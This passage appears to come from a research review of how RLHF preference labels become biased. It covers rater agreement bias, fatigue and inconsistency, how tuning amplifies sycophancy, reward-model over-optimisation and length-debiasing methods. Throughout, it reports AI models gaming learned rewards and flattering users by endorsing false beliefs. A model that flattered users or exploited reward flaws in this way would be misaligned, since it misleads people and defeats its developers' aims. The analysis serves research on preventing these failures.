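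OpenAI's checks before the release relied on users' reactions as well. Its trials with small groups of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from DeepLearning.AI, the favourable results persuaded the company to go ahead, although some expert testers had said that the model seemed slightly "off". The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention sycophancy. The trials could not independently check the training signal, because both depended on what users liked at the time.

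The GPT-4o case shows that a company with a great deal of data on its users' preferences can approve a model that many of those users then find insincere. OpenAI planned to address this by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. The case is often cited as proof that users' approval teaches models to flatter, but the evidence is a developer's account of a failure, not a controlled experiment. OpenAI did not release versions that differed only in their use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

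### Support or a shared mistake?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. A rater may know that the user is wrong but prefer the answer that seems kinder, spares the user embarrassment or offers emotional support. Or the rater may share the false belief and choose the answer that agrees because it seems true.

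In either case, the bias favours the user's position rather than one side of a debate. Raters might reward agreement with a user who calls climate change a hoax and also with one who exaggerates its effects. Including equal numbers of both kinds of user would not remove the bias, because the reward model could still learn to reward agreement. The paper's main result is a theorem about how optimisation can then amplify such a bias.

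In the 2023 test of misconceptions, raters were less reliable when the false statement was more plausible. This suggests that many shared the misconception or could not tell that it was false, since plausibility should have made little difference if they had chosen sycophantic answers only out of kindness. In the regression on HH-RLHF, agreement with the user predicted raters' choices even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness, which Shapira and colleagues cite as evidence that support for the user plays a role. But GPT-4 judged the truthfulness of each answer, and a rater with a mistaken belief would have judged it differently, so raters may still have shared the user's mistake.

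If shared mistakes matter, it should also matter who rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic reward models and policies when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers (author-coupled labelling). They have not tested this conjecture.

Suppose that 20% of people hold some false belief. Raters who hold it choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 70% of the time, and other raters do so 30% of the time. If a user with the belief writes a prompt and independent raters judge the answers, the agreeing answer wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the correction higher. If users with the belief rate the answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 70% of the time, so the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

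Independent raters help in this example only because most of them don't hold the false belief. If 80% of people held it, the agreeing answer would win 62% of the time even with independent raters. Using independent raters would also make little difference if raters chose agreement out of kindness, unless people are kinder to themselves than to strangers.

Existing data give mixed support to the conjecture that people defend their own mistakes. In conversations with invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote as users, and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. For valid factual claims, the two margins were almost the same, so Chatbot Arena voters did not simply like agreement more in general. This fits the conjecture. But when only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, HH-RLHF raters chose it slightly more often than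 Chatbot Arena voters did, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

Researchers could test why raters favor agreement by collecting prompts from people with a false belief, asking several independent raters whether they hold that belief, and then showing the same two answers to the raters and the prompt writers. If raters who hold the belief choose the agreeing answer about as often as the prompt writers do, and the other raters rarely choose it, shared mistakes explain the bias. If raters who know the belief is false also choose the agreeing answer, they are probably rewarding support for the user, and using independent raters will not be enough to prevent the bias.

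## Do tiredness and unsettled opinions change the labels?

Length, tone and agreement are features of the answer. A rater's choice could also depend on things unrelated to the answer, such as how long the rater has been working, how the question is worded, or whether the rater has an opinion on the matter.

### Time on task

Textbooks list fatigue among the causes of bad preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters' labels can change over time and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. But no published study appears to have measured how the quality of preference labels for language models changes over a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reviewed the evidence publicly available in September 2026 and found that most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

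Workers in those neighbouring jobs do describe such effects. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one person who labelled misogynistic tweets said their mood that day could decide a borderline case. Another had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech, though not during other tasks. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five layouts of a hate-speech labelling task and raised the possibility of order and fatigue effects, but did not test for them. *Who and What?* (2026) expresses doubt that researchers can reliably measure a rater's mood or brief distractions.

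The most detailed measurements come from a small study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in seven batches. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 if raters agree only as often as chance would produce, 1 if they always agree), fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels to choose from, this means that two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

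Some of the evidence suggests fatigue. As the work went on, the students more often gave the same label to several tweets in a row, though the trend was weak for one student. Longer tweets produced hardly any more disagreement than short ones, so harder material probably doesn't explain the decline in agreement. Speed doesn't explain it either, because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their pace had levelled off.

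The time between the students' labels predicted their agreement best. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute, kappa was 0.98, but when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over more days, so the study can't separate the effect of the gap between raters from the effect of several weeks' work. The near-perfect agreement is also hard to interpret. The students could not see one another's labels, but people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together, and they are probably about equally tired.

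### Errors that strained raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider strain that affects many raters at once. They hypothesize that people who work under sustained distress come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. Raters might carry the strain over from safety labelling or develop it during preference work itself, when the prompts concern abuse or self-harm. The paper contains no data from raters to test this hypothesis.

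It does make five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they will prefer validating answers. Only companies that hold raters' records could check this. The other four concern finished models:

- The comforting style should be strongest in replies about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Models trained with different groups of raters under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.
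- Affected models should offer more validation for each piece of advice or referral.
- When a user hints at suicide, affected models should engage supportively more often and give fewer standard refusals.

A company could produce the same style deliberately, so finding it in a model would not show that strained raters caused it. Stable labels would count against the hypothesis, provided researchers had accounted for changes in topic, instructions and the model being rated.

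The paper identifies a real gap in quality control, whether or not its hypothesis is right. If strain pushed all raters towards comforting answers, they would agree slightly more often, as they would if they shared a taste for length. A developer who monitors agreement would then see the data apparently improve as the bias set in. Testing the reward model on held-out choices by the same strained raters would not help, because a model that had learned the bias would predict those choices better. To notice the shift, the developer would have to compare labels from different times, for example by giving raters comparable pairs at the beginning and end of the week.

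### The same answer, a different score

Showing a rater the same item twice can reveal instability that comparing different raters would miss. Political scientists have done this since the 1960s. Philip Converse found that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their two sets of answers were only weakly related on several issues. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and had answered anyway, giving what are called non-attitudes. Psychologists later described constructed preferences, which people form while answering, so they depend on the wording and context. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when the same treatment is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

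Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for tiredness and unsettled opinions in existing data on language models. They first used PRISM, a dataset introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), in which 1,500 people from many countries scored models' answers in their own conversations. The researchers searched for cases in which one person had scored nearly identical material more than once, and counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By their count, the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of such pairs.

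The 56.4% figure probably overstates the problem. In the paper's main count, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and only 65 of those 136 involved identical answers. The 56.4% seems to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs with matching prompts, of which 55% were inconsistent. In PRISM, four models answer each opening prompt, so many of these pairs may be scores for different answers to the same question, which a careful rater could rightly score differently.

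The 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical are better evidence. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. One rater typed "Hello", received a polite offer of help, and scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
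| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | The greeting, with scores of 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, with scores of 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task or the rater's handling of it went wrong | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's words, with scores of 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
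| Genuine preference that has not settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, with scores of 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The researchers assigned the categories by asking, among other things, whether they could imagine anyone holding a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. This pattern therefore partly reflects the rule they used. They acknowledge that they could not observe what raters were thinking and that others might sort the cases differently.

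The sample is also smaller than it looks, because three scores for one greeting count as three pairs. Since the researchers examined only inconsistent cases, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among all scores. Some of the changes may have been reasonable. If a rater scored the greeting alongside other models' replies, they might have given it a 10 because the others were better.

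Raters have been steadier in some other tests. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of answers were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, although different raters often disagreed about overall similarity and meaning. These were not preference judgements, but they show that people can disagree with one another while each remains consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their preference judgements after three days. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" rather than "slightly better", and the researchers used only the stronger judgements to test models.

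### Judgements of harm

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which collected 15,000 ratings from 100 people of how harmful 150 prompts were. No rater saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. For these three, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

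Average scores help to distinguish noise from bias. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes almost cancelled out, with averages of 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed by that much, but the averages were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted scores in a common direction, which adding more raters would not correct. However, the two reactor requests may not be quite equivalent, since one asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power. Without exact repeats, nobody can tell how much an individual's score would have changed with identical wording.

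Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PluriHarms rater was inconsistent on 36.7% of similar pairs. But this figure includes four pairs that they expected people to score differently, such as a mild and a graphic request for a story about animal cruelty. Of the 240 differences they counted as inconsistencies, about 106 were in the direction they expected.

To find out whether inconsistent raters judge harm differently, the researchers calculated a ratio for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

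inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected if the same number of prompts were drawn at random from all those the rater scored

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. On average, raters with ratios below the median scored prompts 13 points more harmful than raters with ratios above it. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements.

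But the ratio does not measure whether people change their minds, because PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts that range from benign to harmful. Suppose three prompts about weapons range from a question about museum displays to a request for help with an attack. A rater who scores them 85, 90 and 95 has a low variance and a high average. A rater who scores them 10, 50 and 95 has a higher variance and a lower average, but may be distinguishing more carefully between the prompts. Unstable opinions are only one possible cause of the 13-point gap between the two groups of raters.

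The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled it harmful or not by majority, with 50 as the dividing line. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). When they drew only from the less consistent half, it changed on 11 prompts. The published figure is close to the sum of the two (28 of 150, or 18.7%), so the effect of removing inconsistent raters is probably nearer 11%, and it came from discarding half of the raters rather than a few extreme cases.

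Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that removing these raters or giving them less weight improves a reward model.

### What raters believe about the system

A rater may also have a good reason to change a preference. For example, a car might be able to take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and much worse if it doesn't. The rater's choice between them expresses both a value and a belief about how well the car will drive after training.

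In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether such beliefs affect preference data. They told people that their choices would help improve a self-driving car, then showed them 15 pairs of simulated driving clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and the other more cautious. Before seeing these pairs, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing.

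The people who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious roughly two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered only 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and only the answers in which they were extremely confident. The crash video made people's written comments about the car more negative, but it may also have made them more cautious about driving in general.

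In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random on a grid with cliffs, and how often the simulated raters assumed it would. The agent usually scored higher when the raters' assumption was accurate, but not always. When it moved at random half the time, it scored higher with labels from raters who knew this than with labels from raters who assumed perfect control (−7.4 against −8.5). When it moved at random 10% of the time, the raters who assumed perfect control gave labels that led to a higher score (3.1 against 1.5).

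The experiment did not involve language models, but the same thing could happen with them. A rater who expects a chatbot to get drug doses wrong may prefer a reply that sends the user to a pharmacist, even when the other reply gives the correct dose. The Bradley–Terry model would treat this choice as evidence that the reply with the correct dose is worse. The developer could not tell from the label that the rater would have chosen differently if they had trusted the chatbot.

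### Careless, badly measured or absent

When someone scores the same answer 87 and later 54, they may have been careless once, they may have a real preference that the question measured badly, or they may have had no preference until they were asked for one.

Carelessness is the simplest explanation. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in preference labels often exceeds 20%. Developers can catch careless raters by asking questions with known answers, but most preference questions have none. Ghafouri and colleagues object that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently, and that these inconsistencies vary with wording and content. But a rater can pass every attention check and still be careless about particular items, for example by putting the slider anywhere for a greeting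 because the score doesn't seem to matter. The greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100 could therefore reflect carelessness as easily as a non-attitude.

It could also be an example of bad measurement. The same rater might have called the greeting acceptable all three times if that had been the question, and made distinctions they didn't really have only because they were given a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having raters simply choose between acceptable and unacceptable for such content. The format of the question can matter for other answers too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared preferences given as ratings and as rankings, and found inconsistencies between the two among both people and language models. The rate of inconsistency among people hardly changed with different groups of three raters, so a few unusual individuals were not responsible. Psychologists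 have known about a similar effect since 1971, when Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose one option but put a higher number on the other.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives some support to the possibility that raters have no preference at all. Fifty people chose the better of two answers in an ordinary comparison task. Four times per person, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they had to explain the choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One person chose an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

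Wu concludes that raters construct preferences as they go. But the swaps came after the choices, so they do not show that the original choices were arbitrary. People can prefer a text for good reasons and soon forget its wording, or trust the website's record over their own memory. About 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations matched the answer originally chosen. The answers in each pair may also have been close in quality, since these raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. The experiment does show that a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a rater meant the choice.

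Raters without a preference add only noise if they choose at random, but they do more harm if they all fall back on the same cue. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason. A rater who has no view about two answers might likewise choose the longer or more confident one, and the labels would then look like a preference for length or confidence.

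Repeating some items would show a developer how unstable the labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a job with 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. To find out why the labels are unstable, researchers would have to vary the conditions. Better pay and more time should reduce carelessness. If raters have a preference but the question measures it badly, their answers should change with the wording or the scale and stay the same when these do. Raters with no opinion should often choose "no preference" if the form allows it. If careful raters still gave different answers to an identical question, they might have had no preference beforehand for a better procedure to measure.

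## How does a small bias in the labels become a larger one in the model?

In the public datasets, raters favour agreement and length only slightly, but tuned models can favour them strongly. Shapira and colleagues proved a theorem that shows how this can happen with agreement. It covers the last step of RLHF, which begins once the reward model is finished.

### How tuning reweights a model's answers

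In this step, training searches for the policy with the largest value of

average reward − (1/η) × KL divergence from the original model

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The optimisation strength, η, is how hard training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. The larger it is, the less the model loses by drifting. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each answer the probability

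original probability × exp(η × reward) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(η × reward) over the original model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Tuning of this kind changes how often answers appear but adds none that the original model could not have written.

The theorem follows from this formula. For any trait of an answer, such as whether it endorses the user's claim,

change in the trait's average = Cov(trait, exp(η × reward)) / Z

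Cov is the covariance across the original model's answers. A trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights.

Suppose the original model endorses a false claim in 30% of its answers, and an endorsement always scores 0.5 more than a correction. At η = 1, each endorsement has exp(0.5) = 1.65 times the weight of a correction. The endorsements have a total weight of 0.3 × 1.65 = 0.49, against 0.7 for the corrections, so they make up 0.49 / 1.19 = 41% of the tuned model's answers. At η = 4, each endorsement has exp(2) = 7.39 times the weight, and the rate rises to 76%. The table gives the results for other starting points.

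| Original rate of endorsement | η = 1 | η = 4 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99% |

With a difference of 0.5, raters choose the endorsement 62% of the time. A model that starts at 50% matches its raters at η = 1 and is more one-sided than they are at larger η. Even a difference of 0.24, about the most that Sharma and colleagues attributed to agreement in HH-RLHF, would raise a model's endorsement rate from 30% to 53% at η = 4.

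If the original model never endorses the claim, the rate of endorsement stays at zero, because zero times any weight is zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely protected. But if the model endorses the claim even 1% of the time, strong enough optimisation can turn that 1% into a majority.

The values of η in the example are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling η. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different tuned models. A developer who checks only whether a reward model picks the right answer from each pair will miss this difference.

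### From raters' choices to scores

When η is small, exp(η × reward) is close to 1 + η × reward, and the change in the trait is approximately η × Cov(trait, reward). For a yes-or-no trait that a fraction p of the original answers have, this becomes

change in the rate ≈ η × p × (1 − p) × (average score with the trait − average score without it)

Agreement becomes more common under weak optimisation if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. In the example, η = 0.1 would raise the rate of agreement by about one percentage point.

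Shapira and colleagues relate this gap in average scores to the raters' preferences. For every possible pair of one agreeing answer and one correction, they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs. This average equals the gap in scores if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly. It does not include comparisons between two agreeing answers or between two corrections.

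Because the statistic averages log-odds, it can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement. Suppose raters prefer nine tenths of the agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer the remaining tenth, which they find appalling, only 1% of the time. They then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the appalling ones, so the average is about −0.09, and weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. Researchers have measured the margins in public datasets by counting wins and losses, so those margins are not enough to tell whether training will make a model agree more or less often.

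In this example, a little more optimisation reverses the result. At η = 1, the appalling answers have almost no weight, while each of the other agreeing answers has 1.5 times the weight of a correction. If the original model agreed 30% of the time, the tuned model agrees 37% of the time. The result reverses because very low scores pull down an average, while exponential weights depend mostly on the highest scores.

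Testing a lightly tuned model can also mislead a developer, because a few very high scores matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose that every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 5% are exceptionally persuasive and score 3, and the other 95% score 0, so agreeing answers average only 0.15. Starting from 30%, the rate of agreement falls to 24% at η = 1 but reaches 55% at η = 2, where the exceptionally persuasive answers make up more than half of all answers. Shapira and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which rare, excellent corrections prevail under strong optimisation.

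The link between raters and scores can also fail if no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing answers and two corrections in which some preferences form a cycle: raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. The statistic is positive, at 0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are slightly lower for agreement. They prove that this cannot happen when the statistic is large compared with the reward model's average error on such pairs.

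### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They reused prompts from Sharma and colleagues in which the user either suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to correct any mistake. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

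On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for prompts that challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the corrective answers scored higher, so by the theorem, weak optimisation would make the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

The two sets of answers may have differed in more than agreement. Instructions to support the user can also produce a warmer, more assertive style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no mistake to correct. The 30% to 40% is best read as the share of prompts on which supportive answers scored higher, whether for their agreement or their style.

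The researchers then tested whether the gap in scores predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This has a similar effect to tuning, except that only the order of the scores matters. With N = 64, an answer that outscores 99% of the original model's answers becomes about 34 times as likely to appear, while an answer with a middling score is almost never picked.

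On prompts where agreement had scored higher, sycophancy rose as N grew, and on the other prompts it fell. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the gap in scores and to choose the answers. But they had measured the gap on answers that another model was instructed to write, so the result shows that the gap carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions.

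A tuned version of one model was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than the version from before reinforcement learning. This is only one pair of models, and a gap on a minority of prompts does not by itself explain the rise. For agreement to increase overall, the shifts on those prompts would have to be larger than the opposite shifts on the rest.

The theorem assumes an ideal form of RLHF in which training finds the exact solution for each prompt separately. Its link to raters' choices also assumes a reward model with unlimited comparisons and no limit on what it can represent. Real training only approximates that solution. A neural network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding agreement with users who are right may change its answers to users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such departures could alter the predicted effect.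 They also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but they do not test it in training.

### Length and lists

The same theorem applies to any trait that can be expressed as a number within limits, including length. The result for length depends on whether longer answers score higher among those the model already writes. Shen and colleagues found this correlation between length and score in 4,000 answers from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

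Suppose a model's answers average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 60, their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between length and score is 0.3. If both follow bell curves, each unit of η adds 0.3 × 60 × 1 = 18 tokens to the average length, which reaches 218 tokens at η = 1 and 272 at η = 4. The average keeps rising with η while the tuned model's longer answers score higher than its shorter ones, even if its answers are already longer than any the raters saw.

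Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this kind of change at Google. In their data, the preferred summaries of Reddit posts were slightly longer than the rejected ones. After RLHF, the model's summaries were about twice as long as before and far longer than those in the preference data. Raters had also slightly preferred summaries that copied from the post, and after RLHF the longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post doubled as well.

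About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after RLHF the share of the chatbot's answers with lists rose to roughly 50%. By the formula for tuning, a rise from 8% to 50% requires η times the difference in score to be about 2.4. Since raters had shown no overall preference for lists, most of that difference probably came from the reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five reward models that differed in their random starting points and in the text they had learned from. The rise occurred with three of them and with the average of all five, so it was not specific to one reward model. The researchers suggest that tuning moves a model towards answers unlike those in the preference data, and that for such answers, reward models trained on the same comparisons all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

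### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

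The true score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score under best-of-N selection followed the curve

true score = d(a − b d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term was b log d instead of b d. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the decline was less severe. Adding a penalty for drift only stopped the process earlier on the same curve, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

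*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* discusses what could cause such a decline. If a reward model's scores equal the true scores plus independent, bell-shaped noise, optimisation partly selects for answers that the noise happened to score too high. The true score then rises less than expected, but it still rises. For it to fall, the errors must have some structure. One possibility is that longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimisation then makes answers so long that this is no longer true. The researchers had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

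Over-optimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the true score. It also found that smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

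More comparisons reduce over-optimisation, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters. It found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. Random errors in the labels did not change the form of this law.

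These experiments measure how far a reward model departs from the judge whose choices it learned, so they don't count any bias in the judge as an error. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is raters who choose answers that only appear to do what the raters want, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann for the deeper form of the problem. Shapira and colleagues study the opposite case, in which the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly but agreement with false claims can still increase.

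A developer can face both problems at once. Fresh judgements from the same raters could show that summaries have become longer than the raters like, but might not show that the model agrees with false claims more often, if the raters favour such agreement.

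## Can the biases be removed without deciding what raters should have preferred?

Developers who find a bias in preference data can keep the raters' labels and change what the reward model learns from them. They can subtract the effect of length from the scores, give less weight to choices that look biased, penalise agreement with false claims, or drop unreliable raters. Each correction needs a rule for telling which part of a choice is a mistake. The labels don't contain that rule, so developers have to supply it themselves or take it from a source they trust, such as an answer key or another model.

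### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's score for every token. This is right if length has no value of its own and each extra token raises the score by the same undeserved amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* casts doubt on the second assumption. After training an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's data, the researchers trained a small network to predict the model's scores from answer length alone. The curve it learned rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed deduction per token must therefore be too small for short answers, too large for long ones, or both.

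The researchers then trained the reward model further, both to predict the raters' choices and to give scores uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Training switched between the two networks every eight steps so that the curve continued to fit any remaining dependence on length. To test the result, they used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers and tuned a language model on the new labels. GPT-4 compared the model's answers from before and after this tuning. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

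| | Ordinary reward model | Fixed charge per token | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | 80.7% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | 56.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| Average length after tuning, in tokens | 254 | 227 | 174 |
| Win rate after tuning | 61.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate after tuning | 58.6% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

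The paper treats the smaller accuracy gap between the first two rows as a sign that the reward model has stopped using length as a shortcut. But raters chose the longer answer in 58% of these pairs. If some of those answers were better because they contained more, an imperfect reward model that gave length the right weight would still be more accurate on the pairs where the longer answer won. Equal accuracy is the right target only if length is no evidence of quality, and the paper itself questions that premise.

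The uncorrected win rate is better evidence, because GPT-4 usually prefers longer answers, yet here it favoured the model that wrote the shortest ones. The share of prompts on which the model followed checkable instructions also rose, though only from 17.4% to 19.0%.

In 2023, Shen and colleagues tried to remove the bias without measuring length. They trained two reward models together so that their combined score predicted the raters' choices. One model was large, and the other was much smaller, learned faster and received its input with random noise added. The researchers expected the smaller model to absorb crude patterns such as length, and they discarded it before tuning. One model tuned this way gave answers about 15% shorter than those from ordinary RLHF, and human raters preferred its answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The correlation between score and length fell only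 modestly, for example from 0.39 to 0.30. The researchers accept that their method may not eliminate the bias.

This method assumes that whatever a small model learns quickly is error. In a test with models of 7.1 billion parameters, the model meant to capture only bias predicted 66.7% of the raters' choices, and the main model predicted 67.5%. Always picking the longer answer would predict about 58% of choices in a version of the same data, so the bias model had probably learned some of what makes an answer good.

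In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have the developer name a feature that should not affect the score, such as length. Ideally, they would train on pairs of answers that differ only in that feature, but it is very hard to cut an answer from 100 tokens to 50 without changing anything else. They instead group answers by length and add a penalty when the distribution of scores differs between groups. Under their causal model of how raters choose, any reward model that ignored length would pass this test, but one that passes might still respond to length in other ways. The test is also too strict if the longer answers in the data really are better on average. A second version allows for chosen answers being longer by comparing the groups separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones.

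The same method can target sycophancy. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which an unsure user suggests an answer, and put the words "Yes, you are right" before the chosen reply in 80% of pairs and before the rejected reply in the rest. After tuning with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled replies on 93% of the test prompts. The two versions of the correction reduced that share to 63% and 20%. In the prompts they describe, however, the user suggests the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment shows that the method can suppress a phrase the developer has named, but not that it can separate flattery from deserved agreement. A footnote in the paper about learning "true" causal relationships defines "true" as "the user's belief about what is true".

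### Giving less weight to suspect choices

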